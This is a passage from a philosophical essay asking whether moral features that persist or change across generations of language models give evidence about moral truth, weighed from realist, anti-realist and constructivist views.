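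This example also shows why moral history gives limited support to pessimism about moral concepts. The biggest change was in whom people thought they could harm or treat unfairly, while the concepts of harm and unfairness survived. In the terms used for features, this is closer to persistence with a change in use, or at most restructuring. Some moral concepts, such as family honour in many societies, have lost much of their influence, but even people who reject these concepts usually still understand them.

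### Whether the induction reaches moral features

There are good reasons to expect some turnover in moral features. The evidence from vision models suggested that coarse moral distinctions would recur more widely than fine ones, and the studies of language models roughly fit this. All 14 models that Liga and colleagues studied had a general circuit for evaluation, but the strength of particular moral foundations differed between model families. Human moral beliefs have also changed over time, and future models will learn from text that reflects any further changes.

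But it's hard to say what turnover or persistence would prove, because both have obvious explanations that don't involve moral truth. Suppose a developer trains every generation of its models not to help with violence. Each model will need some way to recognise violence, so the feature will persist for as long as the policy does. If the developer then relaxed the policy for historical fiction, the feature might split in two without anyone discovering anything about ethics. Shared training data can also make a feature persist.

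The pessimist's conclusion may still be right, for a simpler reason than the induction. A moral feature is useful to a language model if it helps the model predict what people write or produce answers that they reward, and for that it only has to track what people think. A model trained entirely on the writings of a slave-owning society, for example, would benefit from a feature that classed a slave's escape with theft, because the writers would have described escape that way. The feature might persist in every larger model trained on the same text, yet it would be no guide to whether escaping was wrong.

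So even if every moral feature persists, the usefulness of these features is only weak evidence that they are true. AlphaZero would have lost games if it had misjudged the value of a queen, but a language model faces no comparable penalty for a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares.

Researchers could learn more by training models on text from societies or periods that had little contact with one another. If the models developed the same feature for cruelty, no single society's writing habits could explain it. Human nature could still explain it, because people everywhere dislike pain. It would also be difficult to find enough such text.

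### What different views of morality imply

None of these studies addresses what its results mean for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether any are true. The same result can support different conclusions depending on one's metaethical view.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They could welcome the persistence of a feature for cruelty and explain it by saying that people perceive that cruelty is wrong and write accordingly, and that models learn from what people write. Persistence supports only the claim that models learn from what people write. Realists still need an independent argument that people's moral judgements respond to moral facts.

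Moral realists can accept turnover in models' features and still believe in moral facts. If a later model lost its feature for cruelty, cruelty would be no less wrong, just as wheels would still exist if a network stopped using them to recognise cars. Realists might say that the later model had got worse, but they couldn't say this about every change they dislike without some way to tell moral improvement from decline, and ethics, unlike chess, has no agreed test for that. Turnover should therefore make realists less confident that they can learn moral facts by examining a model.

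Anti-realists can accept that a feature tracks something real, such as physical injury, but they deny that there is a further fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, that causing the injury is wrong. They would expect features to persist while people's attitudes stay the same and to change when those attitudes change. Their view fits both outcomes, so neither is strong evidence for it. Agreement between models trained on text from unconnected societies would be harder for them to explain, but they could reply that every society has to limit violence and make people keep their promises, so similar norms could arise everywhere even if there were no such moral facts.

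Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on us. On one common version, a moral principle is correct if people would agree to it under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and unable to force terms on each other. A constructivist would therefore care why a feature persisted. If a feature survived because a company kept rewarding it, its survival has no bearing on whether people would agree to the principle behind it. It would be more relevant if people still endorsed the judgements that depend on the feature after examining them and hearing the objections.

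The same goes for turnover. A constructivist learns nothing when a feature disappears because a company has changed its training data. But if developers remove a feature after a fair and informed public debate, it may well have reflected a principle that people had reason to reject. Verdicts that change when a model reasons for longer fall somewhere in between. The extra reasoning may bring up considerations that people would also find persuasive, but on this view people's agreement is what counts, so someone would have to put those considerations to them.
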